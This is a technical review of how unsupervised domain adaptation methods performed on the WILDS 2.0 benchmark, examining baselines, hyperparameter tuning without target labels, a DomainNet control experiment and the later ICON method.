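Limited training is another possible cause. Sagawa and colleagues gave the fully labeled runs a similar amount of computation, so the model probably saw each of the 2.9 million extra reviews only about once. Longer training might have raised the 54.7%.

Part of the gap between the average and the 10th-percentile reviewer is sampling noise. Even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, some people's 75 test reviews would happen to be harder than others'. Koh and colleagues calculated that the 10th-percentile reviewer would score 65.4% in that case, so chance alone would produce 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap they observed.

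### Too little headroom to judge the methods

A method that recovered 13% of the headroom, as Noisy Student did on the satellite images, would gain 0.4 points on CivilComments and 0.3 on Amazon. The experiments could not have detected gains this small, because the standard errors of the differences for Pseudo-Label and masked language modeling are between 0.6 and 1.4 points. The results do rule out large benefits, but the fully labeled runs already make these unlikely for any method that only predicts the missing labels.

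Methods with a different training objective can exceed the fully labeled score. The WILDS 1.0 method that focuses on the worst-performing group reached 70.0% on CivilComments, slightly above the fully labeled run, using identity annotations but no additional comments. Sagawa and colleagues also conclude that subpopulation shifts call for other approaches, since standard training can produce models that perform poorly on some groups even with a large labeled dataset.

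### Continued pretraining had helped before

Masked language modeling, which trains a model to fill in missing words, had worked better in earlier studies. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) took RoBERTa, a language model already trained on 160 gigabytes of text, and continued its pretraining separately on four kinds of text. They then fine-tuned each version on two classification tasks. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs.

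| Text | Task | Labeled training examples | RoBERTa | With continued pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | Relations between chemicals and proteins | 4,169 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 2.3 |
| Biomedical papers | Roles of sentences in abstracts | over 18,000 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 0.4 |
| Computer science papers | Purpose of a citation | 1,688 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 12.4 |
| Computer science papers | Relations between terms | 3,219 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 3.5 |
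| News | Partisanship | 515 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 1.6 |
| News | Topic | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| Amazon reviews | Helpfulness of a review | 115,251 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 1.4 |
| Amazon reviews | Sentiment of a movie review | 20,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 0.4 |

The benefit depended on the text being relevant. When Gururangan and colleagues pretrained on unrelated text instead, most scores fell below those of the original RoBERTa.

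#### Is the text too familiar?

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that online comments and product reviews are closer to the original pretraining text than the biomedical and computer science papers in the earlier study. The two largest gains in the table are on computer science papers, which partly supports this. Gururangan and colleagues also found that the vocabulary of RoBERTa's pretraining text overlaps strongly with that of news and reviews, but much less with that of scientific papers.

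But the earlier study included 24.75 million Amazon reviews, and its gains there were small. The 1.4-point gain on helpfulness could be due to chance, and a gain of 0.4 points, as on movie reviews, would have been too small to detect in WILDS 2.0. So the lack of a detectable gain on Amazon in WILDS 2.0 doesn't contradict the earlier study.

Two facts count against the explanation. Before continued pretraining, RoBERTa was worse at predicting missing words in reviews than in any of the other three kinds of text, with a loss of 2.10 compared with 1.32 for biomedical papers. Reviews are short, which may make the words harder to predict, but a loss this high is hardly a sign that RoBERTa already handled them well. DistilBERT, the model in WILDS 2.0, should also have had more to learn than RoBERTa, because its larger relative BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, while RoBERTa was also trained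 on news and web pages shared on Reddit.

#### Does scoring by subgroup hide the benefit?

Sagawa and colleagues' other explanation is that WILDS 2.0 measures performance on particular groups, whereas the earlier study adapted models to new subject areas. If the choice of metric were obscuring a benefit, average accuracy should have risen. It was 0.4 points lower on CivilComments and 0.1 lower on Amazon, so the metric can't explain the null result. The lack of a new subject area may still matter, but that is nearly the same as saying the text was already familiar.

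#### The number of labels

The studies also differ in how many labels the models had. In the table above, the four tasks with fewer than 5,000 labeled examples gained about 5 points on average, and the other four gained about half a point. Gururangan and colleagues also repeated one task, on sentences in biomedical abstracts, with only 500 labels. Continued pretraining then raised the score by 3.2 points, from 79.3 to 82.5, compared with 0.4 points with the full training set. The model, text and task were the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the number of labels.

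Both WILDS text datasets have about 250,000 labeled examples, more than any task in the earlier study. With so many labels, fine-tuning may teach the model most of what continued pretraining could. Repeating the WILDS 2.0 experiment with 500 or 5,000 labels could test this.

The pretraining itself was also shorter, at about 8 million texts, counting repeats, compared with about 26 million in the earlier study.

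### Later results depend on the baseline

Two later methods had higher reported scores with unlabeled comments. Okapi, the method that pairs similar labeled and unlabeled examples, reached 69.7% in the worst group, 3.1 points above the 66.6% for standard training in WILDS 2.0 and higher than the fully labeled run. But when Bartlett and colleagues repeated standard training with the same settings, they got 68.5%. Against this baseline, Okapi's lead is 1.2 points, or 0.9 times its standard error.

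*Make the U in UDA Matter* (2023), the paper that introduced ICON, reports 68.8% on CivilComments and 54.7% on Amazon. It compares these scores with the WILDS 2.0 baselines of 66.6% and 54.2%. The CivilComments score is only 0.3 points above Bartlett and colleagues' baseline and slightly below the 69.2% that Koh and colleagues got with balanced classes. The Amazon score corresponds to 41 correct predictions out of 75, which standard training apparently also reached in two of its three runs.

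The three baselines for CivilComments, all DistilBERT models trained without unlabeled data, range from 66.6% to 69.2%. This 2.6-point spread is almost as large as the 2.8-point gain credited to 1.55 million labels, so the true room for improvement may be even smaller. Single runs also vary by about 2 points. With that much noise, a true gain of 1 point would need about 32 runs of each method to reach twice its standard error.

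## Whether the code, the tuning or the choice of methods explains the result

Most of the methods failed on most of the WILDS datasets, but the experiment could be the cause rather than the methods. The code might contain errors, the search might have missed good settings, or newer methods might have done better. Errors in the code probably don't explain most of the image results. Poor settings are a more plausible explanation, because earlier successes with such methods mostly relied on labels from the target distribution, and WILDS 2.0 does not allow those labels to be used for tuning.

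### The same code on photos and sketches

To check their code, Sagawa and colleagues ran it on DomainNet, a standard benchmark of about 600,000 pictures in six styles. They trained on 120,906 labeled photos and 48,212 unlabeled sketches, then tested on 20,916 other sketches. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation over three replicates in parentheses. The last column gives results published for this task in 2021, from Berthelot and colleagues for Noisy Student and from Zhang and colleagues for the rest.

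| Method | Photos | Sketches | Difference from baseline | Published, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no augmentation | 82.6 | 34.9 (0.2) | −1.0 | – |
| Standard training (baseline) | 82.5 | 35.9 (0.3) | – | – |
| CORAL | 79.1 | 33.6 (0.6) | −2.3 | – |
| DANN | 77.8 | 39.4 (0.8) | +3.5 | 40.0 |
| Pseudo-Label | 79.9 | 36.1 (0.4) | +0.2 | 40.6 |
| FixMatch | 80.8 | 50.2 (0.4) | +14.3 | 45.3 |
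| Noisy Student | 82.0 | 39.7 (0.2) | +3.8 | 32.6 |
| SwAV | 79.0 | 38.2 (0.4) | +2.3 | – |

FixMatch gained 14.3 points, more than any method gained on WILDS. DANN, Noisy Student and SwAV also clearly beat the baseline. Sagawa and colleagues count Pseudo-Label as a success too, but its 0.2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

DANN scores close to its published result. FixMatch scores 4.9 points higher than published, and stronger augmentation of the labeled photos accounts for 0.9 of those points. Noisy Student scores 7.1 points higher, which makes sense because Berthelot and colleagues started from random weights rather than ImageNet weights. Pseudo-Label scores 4.5 points lower, probably because of differences in tuning.

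A serious error in the image classification code for DANN, FixMatch, Noisy Student or SwAV is therefore unlikely. The DomainNet check is most relevant to the camera traps, where the models use the same network (ResNet-50) and start from ImageNet weights. It is weaker evidence for the CORAL and Pseudo-Label code, since neither method clearly beat the baseline there. It doesn't cover masked language modeling or the versions of the methods for poverty maps, wheat and molecules. It also doesn't show that the training setup suits networks that start from random weights, as on the tumor slides.

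### The control had target labels for tuning

To choose settings on DomainNet, Sagawa and colleagues used the true labels of the 48,212 sketches that the methods had trained on without labels. They note that this overestimates how well a method would do in practice, but they followed the customary procedure to keep their scores comparable with published ones. On WILDS, they used labels from the validation domains to choose settings.

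The two experiments differ in tuning as well as in data, and either difference could explain why FixMatch succeeded on sketches and failed on tumor slides. In the abstract of a 2022 workshop talk, Sagawa emphasizes the data, contrasting WILDS with benchmarks that have other types of shifts. To separate the two causes, one could repeat the DomainNet experiment with settings chosen on labeled paintings, or the WILDS experiment with settings chosen on labeled target data.

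Tuning with target labels was already a well-known practice. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) lists several groups that did it and remarks that one can read their results as upper bounds. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) reviewed 49 papers from leading conferences. Of these, 35 came with official code, which used target labels to select models in 33 cases. Six of the papers described a selection method that needs no target labels, but the code for five of them used target labels. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) calls the situation a mini "replication crisis".

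### How much accuracy is lost without target labels

A developer without target labels can still rank models by scores that don't require them. Musgrave and colleagues tested three such scores:

- Information maximization (IM) is high when predictions are confident and spread over many classes.
- Deep embedded validation (DEV) measures errors on labeled source images and gives more weight to images that resemble the target.
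- Soft neighborhood density (SND) is high when target images form tight clusters in the model's feature space.

They found that SND often ranked models in the wrong order, so they also tried reversing its rankings. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy DANN and CORAL lost when these scores replaced target labels, averaged over 11 pairs of source and target. The last row gives each method's average gain over a source-only model on the same pairs when target labels were available for tuning. The gains come from separate runs, so they can only be roughly compared with the losses.

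| | DANN | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with IM | 9.3 | 7.8 |
| Loss with DEV | 5.5 | 12.0 |
| Loss with SND | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| Loss with reversed SND | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Gain over source-only with target labels | 7.7 | 2.4 |

CORAL's loss was larger than its gain with every score, and DANN's loss roughly matched or exceeded its gain with every score except DEV. The losses also varied a lot between pairs. A developer could therefore pick a method that works well with ideal settings and still end up with a worse model than before.

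The formula for IM shows how such a score can mislead:

IM = H(average prediction) − average of H(single prediction), with H(p) = −Σ pₖ · ln pₖ

The entropy H is 0 when one class has all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely. In the unlabeled slides from the fifth hospital, about 5% of the patches contain tumor. A model that is fully confident in every prediction and gets every patch right has an IM of 0.20. A model that is just as confident but predicts tumor for half of the patches has an IM of 0.69, so selecting by IM would pick it over the perfect model, even though at least 45% of its predictions are wrong.

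SND can do even worse, because a model that gives all images nearly the same features gets a high score. When Musgrave and colleagues used SND to choose among methods as well as settings, the model it selected for each of the 11 pairs did no better than guessing.

#### A larger study with DomainNet

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) extended the comparison to ten methods with 100 settings each on 31 pairs. One of the pairs, from photos to sketches in a smaller version of DomainNet, closely resembles the control. On that pair, DANN scored 57.7% with target labels and 47.9% without them, the same score as the source-only model.

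They scored DANN by its accuracy on held-out source images, which had worked best for DANN on average. Adaptation often lowers source accuracy, so this score can favor a model that hasn't adapted. The control shows the same trade-off, since every method that used unlabeled sketches was less accurate on photos than the baseline.

Other methods lost much less. Minimum Class Confusion (MCC), which trains a model to avoid splitting its predictions between classes on target images, fell only from 61.6% to 60.7% with a different score. ATDOC, which takes pseudo-labels from similar images, fell from 53.6% to 53.1%. Of the ten methods, ATDOC is the most similar to FixMatch, which the study did not include. If FixMatch were similarly easy to tune, the lack of target labels would not explain its failure on WILDS.

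#### SKADA-Bench

In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) found smaller losses in accuracy for deep networks. They also tested 20 simpler methods, most of which adapt or reweight fixed features. Some lost up to 10% in accuracy when tuned without target labels. The table gives accuracies in percent for CORAL and DANN, tuned without and with target labels.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Office31 | OfficeHome | Brain signals |
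|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 85 | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| CORAL, no target labels | 93 | 77 | 59 | 54 |
| CORAL, target labels | 93 | 82 | 63 | 54 |
| DANN, no target labels | 90 | 79 | 59 | 41 |
| DANN, target labels | 90 | 76 | 60 | 42 |

On the two sets of object images, Office31 and OfficeHome, CORAL's gain mostly disappeared when it was tuned without target labels. DANN's scores hardly depended on those labels. It did 3 points worse on Office31 with them, but this is probably noise because the final test of each deep network used only one split of the data. On brain signals, DANN scored far below the source-only model with or without target labels, so better tuning within the same search would not have closed the gap.

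The losses may be larger than this table shows. Lalou and colleagues chose the label-free score for each method by its average accuracy on the real targets, so the selection still used some information from target labels.

The benchmark also provides independent evidence on product reviews, although its models and Amazon reviews differ from those in WILDS. None of the 19 simpler methods that ran on these reviews beat the source-only average of 70%. Training on target labels raised the average only to 73%, so there was little room for improvement, as on the WILDS Amazon dataset.

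### Labels from a third domain

The WILDS protocol falls between these two ways of tuning, because it uses true labels from domains that are neither source nor target. This should work better than tuning on source accuracy, since a model that does well at a fourth hospital has already handled one change of hospital. The losses that Musgrave and colleagues measured may therefore not apply to WILDS.

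How well the protocol works depends on how closely the validation data resemble the test data. On both text datasets the resemblance is close, so validation labels are nearly as good as target labels for tuning, and poor tuning is unlikely to explain the lack of gains there. On the tumor slides, the validation data come from the fourth hospital and the test data from the fifth, so settings chosen on the validation data may not suit the test data.

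The protocol has another weakness on datasets with unlabeled target data. On the tumor slides, for example, DANN adapted the model to the fifth hospital, but the team chose DANN's settings by accuracy at the fourth. A setting that adapts the model well to the fifth hospital may not improve accuracy at the fourth, in which case the search would not select it. This biases the results against methods that adapt to a particular target.

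Sagawa and colleagues suggest a possible remedy, which is to use the labeled and unlabeled validation data together. For the tumor slides, it could work like this:

1. Train with each setting on the labeled patches and the unlabeled patches from the fourth hospital.
2. Choose the setting with the highest accuracy on labeled patches from the fourth hospital.
3. Train again with that setting, now using the unlabeled patches from the fifth hospital.

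WILDS 2.0 already contains the necessary data, including 600,030 unlabeled patches from the fourth hospital. FixMatch did better in Bartlett and colleagues' poverty-map experiments, which used unlabeled images from the validation countries, and this weakly supports the idea.

Methods can also succeed despite imperfect tuning. In RLSbench, DANN and FixMatch did well on the tumor task with settings chosen on source data alone.

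Even if better tuning would have helped, the WILDS scores are still informative for a hospital that has no labels of its own, because it couldn't have used such labels to choose settings either. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021) suggests that using a few target labels may be reasonable for methods that are hard to tune without them. Musgrave and colleagues object that anyone with target labels should train on them, because some labeled target data is better than none. The fair comparison would then be with standard training that also uses those labels.

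### Ten settings per method

Sagawa and colleagues tried 10 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method on each dataset, while Musgrave and colleagues tried 100. A small search is a greater handicap for methods with more hyperparameters. Standard training and the second stage of SwAV had only a learning rate to tune. Noisy Student also had the ratio of unlabeled to labeled examples. CORAL, DANN, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch had at least one more hyperparameter, either a penalty weight or a confidence threshold.

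Suppose a third of the range works well for each setting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n random draws is good in all k settings is:

1 − (1 − (1/3)ᵏ)ⁿ

Suppose one-third of the range searched for each setting gives good results. The chance that at least one of 10 random draws has good values for every setting is then 98% with one setting, 69% with two and 31% with three. With 100 draws, the chance for three settings rises to 98%. The one-third is an assumption, but the example shows how the same number of draws can give a method with more settings a lower chance of being tuned well.

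The two methods that succeeded on the tumor and satellite images also had the fewest settings to tune, which fits this explanation. But DANN and FixMatch did well on DomainNet with only 10 draws, so a small search doesn't always miss good settings. Masked language modeling also had only a learning rate to tune in its second stage, but it brought no gain.

### Pretraining with default settings

SwAV and masked language modeling used default settings in their first stages, which can only have lowered their scores relative to a full search over settings. SwAV's gains on tumor and satellite images may therefore be underestimates, and its failures on camera traps and poverty maps are less conclusive.

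SwAV pretraining also had a different stopping rule in the control. It ran for the full 400 passes through the unlabeled images on DomainNet, but on WILDS it stopped once the loss had not fallen by more than 0.3% for five passes in a row. If the features were still improving at that point, longer pretraining might have helped. But SwAV's default settings improved performance on DomainNet and two WILDS datasets, and tuning would require just as much computation from a developer with limited computing power.

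### Would newer methods have done better?

DANN and CORAL were about five years old when WILDS 2.0 appeared. Sagawa and colleagues name six newer forms of domain-invariant training and acknowledge that these can perform better. Musgrave and colleagues tested four of the six under equal conditions, using target labels for tuning. The table gives average accuracies in percent, with MCC added for comparison.

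| Method | Office31 | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 81.3 | 62.6 |
| CORAL | 83.2 | 63.2 |
| DANN | 86.7 | 65.7 |
| Joint Adaptation Networks | 85.5 | 64.6 |
| Conditional Domain Adversarial Networks | 85.3 | 66.0 |
| Adaptive Feature Norm | 85.0 | 63.7 |
| Maximum Classifier Discrepancy | 84.3 | 61.9 |
| MCC | 87.9 | 69.8 |

None of the four newer methods beat DANN on Office31, and only one did on OfficeHome, by 0.3 points. Papers from 2021 reported an average lead of 20.3 points over DANN on the OfficeHome pair where the best method was furthest ahead, while the largest lead Musgrave and colleagues found on any OfficeHome pair was 7.9 points. The larger leads in earlier papers may be partly due to weak baselines, since authors rarely reran DANN.

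DANN's age is therefore a weak objection, but the absence of a method like MCC is more serious. MCC beat DANN by 4.1 points on OfficeHome and lost little when Musgrave and colleagues tuned it without target labels. Lalou and colleagues also found MCC ahead on OfficeHome without target labels, at 66% compared with 59% for DANN. But in the 2021 tests by Musgrave and colleagues, MCC reached only 63.1% on digits with altered backgrounds, where DANN reached 93.8%.

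### Unused data and domain labels

The methods used only one kind of unlabeled data per dataset, which could make them look worse than they are. SwAV, for instance, could have trained on slides from all five hospitals instead of only the fifth. But on most datasets the methods had target data, which should be the most useful kind. Adding other kinds might help further, but it could also dilute the target data.

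The methods, including DANN, also did not use domain labels, such as which camera took each photo. Methods designed for several source domains, such as Multi-source Domain Adversarial Networks, could use them. Leaving the labels out again biases the results against unlabeled data, but by an uncertain amount. In WILDS 1.0, methods that used domain labels without unlabeled data generally did not improve on standard training.

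### A stronger baseline

Augmentation raises the baseline on the three image classification datasets, which shrinks the methods' gains. Of the 18 results (six methods on each dataset), four are higher than standard training with augmentation and 11 are higher than standard training without it. On the tumor slides, for example, CORAL is 7.1 points above the unaugmented baseline but 4.1 points below the augmented one.

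The stronger baseline, which uses augmented images, is the fairer comparison because all six methods use them too. The choice of baseline matters less on DomainNet, where augmentation added only 1.0 point and the four methods with clear gains beat both baselines.

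## A later method tested on all eight datasets

The newest methods in the WILDS 2.0 comparison, FixMatch and SwAV, date from 2020. In *Make the U in UDA Matter* (2023), Yue, Zhang and Sun tested a newer method, Invariant Consistency learning (ICON), on all eight datasets. UDA stands for unsupervised domain adaptation, or learning from labeled source data and unlabeled target data. ICON never scored below standard training with augmentation, and its clearest gains were on tumor slides and land use, the two datasets where SwAV and Noisy Student had already helped. The paper reports that ICON led the benchmark's public leaderboard at the time of the NeurIPS 2023 conference.

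### Correlations that hold only in the labeled data

Yue and colleagues blame the earlier failures on spurious correlations, which link a class to an incidental feature in the labeled data but not elsewhere. Suppose a model has to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Most labeled 0s are dark and most labeled 1s are light, so the model learns to use color as well as shape. In the unlabeled data, most 0s are light and most 1s are dark.

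Self-training then goes wrong because the model confidently labels many light zeros as ones and trains on those labels. Domain-invariant training can fail too, because it can make the two datasets' features alike even by matching the zeros of one with the ones of the other.

But if the unlabeled zeros resemble each other more than they resemble the ones, the digits form two clusters, and a classifier based on color splits both clusters. ICON uses the mismatch between the clusters and the classifier's predictions to steer the classifier away from color.

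The evidence for the diagnosis comes from VisDA-2017, a benchmark with labeled synthetic images and unlabeled photos of 12 kinds of objects. Accuracy on the photos rose and then fell with FixMatch and with CST, a newer self-training method, but kept rising almost steadily with ICON. Yue and colleagues also examined pairs of photos that the classifier handled wrongly, such as two knives that it put in different classes, and measured how often a separate clustering of the photos got these pairs right. During training, this share shrank for ICON but grew for FixMatch and CST, which increasingly disagreed with the clusters where the clusters were correct. CST ended up labeling most knives as skateboards. It is not yet known whether the same thing happens on tumor slides or camera traps.

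### How ICON works

The model has a featurizer and two heads. The classification head predicts the class. The cluster head sorts unlabeled examples into groups and plays no part after training. ICON combines four operations:

1. Cluster the unlabeled data. The cluster head starts from random weights and uses no labels. It learns to group two examples together if the same five features are strongest in both.
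2. Compare pairs of unlabeled examples. The classification head should make similar predictions for two examples in the same cluster and different predictions for two examples in different clusters.
3. Compare pairs of labeled examples in the same way, with true classes in place of clusters.
4. Penalize the variance between the loss on labeled pairs and the loss on unlabeled pairs.

The method works with pairs of examples because a cluster's number doesn't identify its class. Cluster 1 may contain the tumor patches or the normal ones, but either way, two patches in it should have the same class.

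For two examples x and x′, the similarity s of the predictions is the sum over classes of the products of their probabilities:

s = Σ fₖ(x) · fₖ(x′)

The loss for the pair is −ln s if the two are in the same cluster and −ln(1 − s) if they aren't. Suppose the model gives one patch a 0.9 probability of tumor and another 0.8. Then s is 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74. The loss is 0.30 if the patches are in the same cluster and 1.35 if they are in different ones.

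With B_S for the average loss on labeled pairs and B_T for the average on unlabeled pairs, the full loss is:

L = L_lab + B_S + B_T + α · L_self + β · Var(B_S, B_T)

L_lab is the standard training loss, and L_self is an optional self-training loss. On WILDS, Yue and colleagues dropped B_S from the sum because training on L_lab already makes the model learn the classes. For B_T, they used only pairs with confident cluster assignments.

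The variance term discourages the model from fitting one dataset well and the other badly. Losses of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same sum as two losses of 0.5, but their variance is 0.09 instead of zero. The theory behind ICON requires a single classifier that minimizes both losses. The penalty only approximates this requirement, because two equally high losses also have zero variance.

### When the clusters mislead

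Yue and colleagues prove that ICON learns an optimal classifier for both datasets under two assumptions. The first is that the clusters in the unlabeled data match the classes. If the digits differ more in color than in shape, the clusters follow color and ICON learns the wrong cue. Camera-trap photos could likewise cluster by background instead of species. The second assumption is that the number of clusters equals the number of classes. This is doubtful for the camera traps, where 13% of the unlabeled photos show species outside the model's 182 classes.

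The second assumption is that class is the only property that cleanly divides both datasets. Suppose every labeled 0 is dark and every labeled 1 is light, while every unlabeled 0 is light and every unlabeled 1 is dark. Color then separates the unlabeled clusters as well as shape does. A classifier based on color keeps each cluster together but mislabels both, and the mistake can't be detected from the unlabeled data. Collecting some unlabeled examples of a dark 0 and a light 1 would solve the problem.

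CivilComments doesn't fit the diagnosis. Its labeled and unlabeled comments come from the same distribution, so the theory gives no particular reason to expect an improvement there.

### The scores on the eight datasets

The table compares ICON with standard training and with the best 2021 method that used unlabeled data. The older figures come from WILDS 2.0. Each score column shows the in-distribution score, then the out-of-distribution score with its standard deviation. The gains are out-of-distribution, and each is followed in parentheses by its ratio to its standard error. The ratios assume the numbers of replicates that Yue and colleagues describe as standard: ten for tumors, five for poverty maps and comments, and three for the rest.

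| Dataset | Standard training | Best 2021 method | ICON | Gain over standard training | Gain over best 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 / 32.2 (1.2) | Noisy Student: 47.5 / 32.1 (0.7) | 50.6 / 34.5 (1.4) | 2.3 (2.2) | 2.4 (2.7) |
| Camelyon17 | 90.6 / 82.0 (7.4) | SwAV: 92.3 / 91.4 (2.0) | 95.6 / 93.8 (0.3) | 11.8 (5.0) | 2.4 (3.8) |
| FMoW | 60.6 / 34.8 (1.5) | Noisy Student: 61.3 / 37.8 (0.6) | 62.2 / 39.9 (1.1) | 5.1 (4.7) | 2.1 (2.9) |
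| PovertyMap | 0.66 / 0.49 (0.06) | SwAV: 0.60 / 0.45 (0.05) | 0.65 / 0.49 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.0) | 0.04 (1.4) |
| GlobalWheat | 77.8 / 50.5 (1.7) | Noisy Student: 78.8 / 49.3 (3.7) | 78.6 / 52.3 (0.2) | 1.8 (1.8) | 3.0 (1.4) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | – / 28.3 (0.1) | Noisy Student: – / 27.5 (0.1) | – / 28.3 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.8 (14) |
| CivilComments | 89.8 / 66.6 (1.6) | Pseudo-Label: 90.3 / 66.9 (2.6) | 89.7 / 68.8 (1.3) | 2.2 (2.4) | 1.9 (1.5) |
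| Amazon | 72.0 / 54.2 (0.8) | Masked LM: 71.9 / 53.9 (0.7) | 71.9 / 54.7 (0.0) | 0.5 (1.1) | 0.8 (2.0) |

ICON's gain over standard training is more than twice its standard error on four of the eight datasets. The evidence is strong for tumors and land use. It is borderline for camera traps and comments, because a ratio of gain to standard error just above 2 is weak evidence with only three or five replicates. The ratio for molecules is very high only because Noisy Student did worse than standard training there.

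On land use, ICON gained 1.6 points on the training years and 5.1 on the later years, so most of its benefit is in handling the shift. On camera traps, it gained 3.6 points at the training cameras and 2.3 at the new ones. It apparently made the model better at recognizing species in general, without narrowing the gap between old and new cameras. On both datasets, its gain was about a fifth of the gain from true labels for the extra images.

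ICON also had the most consistent results on the tumor slides, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over ten runs. However, if all the runs started from the same pretrained network, that figure doesn't include variation from pretraining.

### Baselines that differ from WILDS 2.0

Yue and colleagues report different baseline scores from Sagawa and colleagues on two datasets:

| Dataset and method | WILDS 2.0 | ICON paper |
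|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap, standard training without augmentation | 0.50 (0.07) | 0.48 (0.04) |
| PovertyMap, standard training | 0.49 (0.06) | 0.48 (0.05) |
| GlobalWheat, standard training | 50.5 (1.7) | 51.0 (0.7) |
| GlobalWheat, Pseudo-Label | 42.7 (4.8) | 42.9 (2.3) |
| GlobalWheat, Noisy Student | 49.3 (3.7) | 46.8 (1.2) |

For poverty maps, the researchers could not reproduce the original scores for standard training, so they used the scores they got by running the same code and commands. Their explanation doesn't cover the wheat scores.

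The choice of baseline changes the conclusion on both datasets. On poverty maps, ICON's correlation of 0.49 is 0.01 above the ICON paper's own baseline but 0.01 below the original baseline without augmentation. On wheat, ICON leads the paper's own baseline by 1.3 points, which is 3.1 times the standard error of that lead. Its lead over the original baseline is larger, at 1.8 points, but the evidence for it is weaker because the original runs varied more.

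The unlabeled data may differ too. *Make the U in UDA Matter* lists 42,445 unlabeled wheat photos and 261,396 unlabeled poverty images in its dataset overview. The first number matches the extra wheat sessions, and the second matches all of PovertyMap's unlabeled images. Sagawa and colleagues used 8,997 wheat photos and 55,275 poverty images from the target domains. The ICON results table also lists the data for both datasets as target data, so it's unclear which images ICON used.

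### How much of the gain comes from other components

ICON builds on other methods, so the fairest comparison is with those methods alone. On the tumor slides, ICON started from a network pretrained with SwAV on data from the training hospitals and the fifth hospital. SwAV alone gained 9.4 points over standard training, so at most 2.4 points of ICON's 11.8-point gain come from its own loss functions. Some of those 2.4 points could come from including the training hospitals in the pretraining.

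For camera traps and land use, Yue and colleagues combined ICON with a version of Noisy Student that updates the pseudo-labels before each pass through the data. The version in WILDS 2.0 generates them only after a teacher model is fully trained. ICON's leads of 2.4 and 2.1 points over the original Noisy Student may therefore be partly due to when the pseudo-labels are updated. On all three image classification datasets, Yue and colleagues also applied EqInv, an earlier technique for emphasizing features related to the class. They did not measure EqInv's separate effect on WILDS.

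They used Pseudo-Label for the two text datasets and no self-training for the other four, saying that self-training doesn't work well on those four. If they based this on the published WILDS 2.0 test scores, target labels influenced the method's design.

The experiments that remove or change single parts of ICON use only VisDA-2017 and Office-Home, a benchmark with 65 kinds of objects in four visual styles. The table gives accuracies in percent.

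| Version | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch alone | 69.1 | 76.6 |
| FixMatch with pair losses | 74.1 | 82.0 |
| FixMatch with pair losses and variance penalty (ICON) | 75.8 | 87.4 |
| ICON with twice as many clusters as classes | 69.7 | 78.6 |
| ICON with half as many clusters as classes | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| ICON with k-means, a standard clustering method | 72.1 | 85.6 |

The pair losses account for three quarters of the gain on Office-Home and half of it on VisDA-2017. Using the wrong number of clusters removes most or all of the gain, which could be a problem when the unlabeled data contain unknown classes.

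Yue and colleagues suggest two reasons why ICON did relatively poorly on poverty maps and molecules. First, neither dataset had a pretrained network available, so they started from models that had been trained on the source labels and already contained the source's biases. Second, neither dataset has a well-defined number of classes. For wealth, they replaced the similarity s with the negative squared difference between two predictions. That number is never positive, so it has no logarithm, and the pair loss must have needed another change that they don't describe. On wheat, ICON's losses train only the part of the detector that classifies boxes.

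### Settings and reproduction

On VisDA-2017, accuracy ranged from 76.8% to 87.4% depending on the weights α and β, so a poor choice could eliminate the advantage over FixMatch. The published scores on VisDA-2017 and Office-Home are the highest in each grid of α and β values, and on both benchmarks the unlabeled images are also the test images. If the weights were chosen from these grids, they were in effect tuned with target labels.

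For WILDS, Yue and colleagues followed the settings released with the original experiments and did not search for new confidence thresholds. They recommend values between 0.5 and 1 for α and between 0.1 and 0.25 for β. The public code page for *Make the U in UDA Matter* gives commands for Office-Home and VisDA-2017 but none for WILDS. The original WILDS settings are on CodaLab, a site for sharing experiments that may no longer be dependable. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that the benchmark's CodaLab download host was unreachable, and it uses a copy of Camelyon17 from another site with exactly the official split sizes.

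Two later papers list ICON as a baseline, apparently without rerunning it. Qu and Xie give the same out-of-distribution scores on camera traps and tumors as the original paper, and the ranges they label as 95% confidence intervals are ICON's standard deviations. Their in-distribution figure for tumors is 90.1%, compared with 95.6% in the original. Khanna and colleagues also list 90.1%, but as a validation score. Both groups probably took the figure from the leaderboard, and it probably refers to the fourth hospital.

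Some of the scores copied into the same table don't match their source. Qu and Xie credit Sagawa and colleagues with 62.3% for CORAL and 64.5% for DANN at the fifth hospital, but the WILDS 2.0 paper reports 77.9% and 68.4%.

Even when baseline scores are copied correctly, a comparison can exaggerate a new method's gain if that method was trained better. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found that minor changes to the training settings raised the FMoW baseline by a relatively large margin. It also found only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on iWildCam, which makes small gains there harder to trust. *UDA-Bench* (2024) reports that, across the field, the accuracy of models trained only on source data varies significantly between codebases for reasons unrelated to adaptation. A convincing test would run standard training, Noisy Student and ICON in one codebase with equal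 tuning.

Part of the ICON paper supports the original finding. Yue and colleagues also tried other recent methods on WILDS 2.0, and these either performed worse than standard training or didn't apply to the data. They don't name these methods or give their scores in the text.

### Later entries and stronger starting models

WILDS leaderboard entries can differ in their starting models and augmentations, although the WILDS home page describes results from both versions as directly comparable. In September 2023, the Camelyon17 leaderboard included one entry with CLIP pretraining and four with custom augmentations. *Feature contamination* (2024) excluded all five from its comparison of algorithms.

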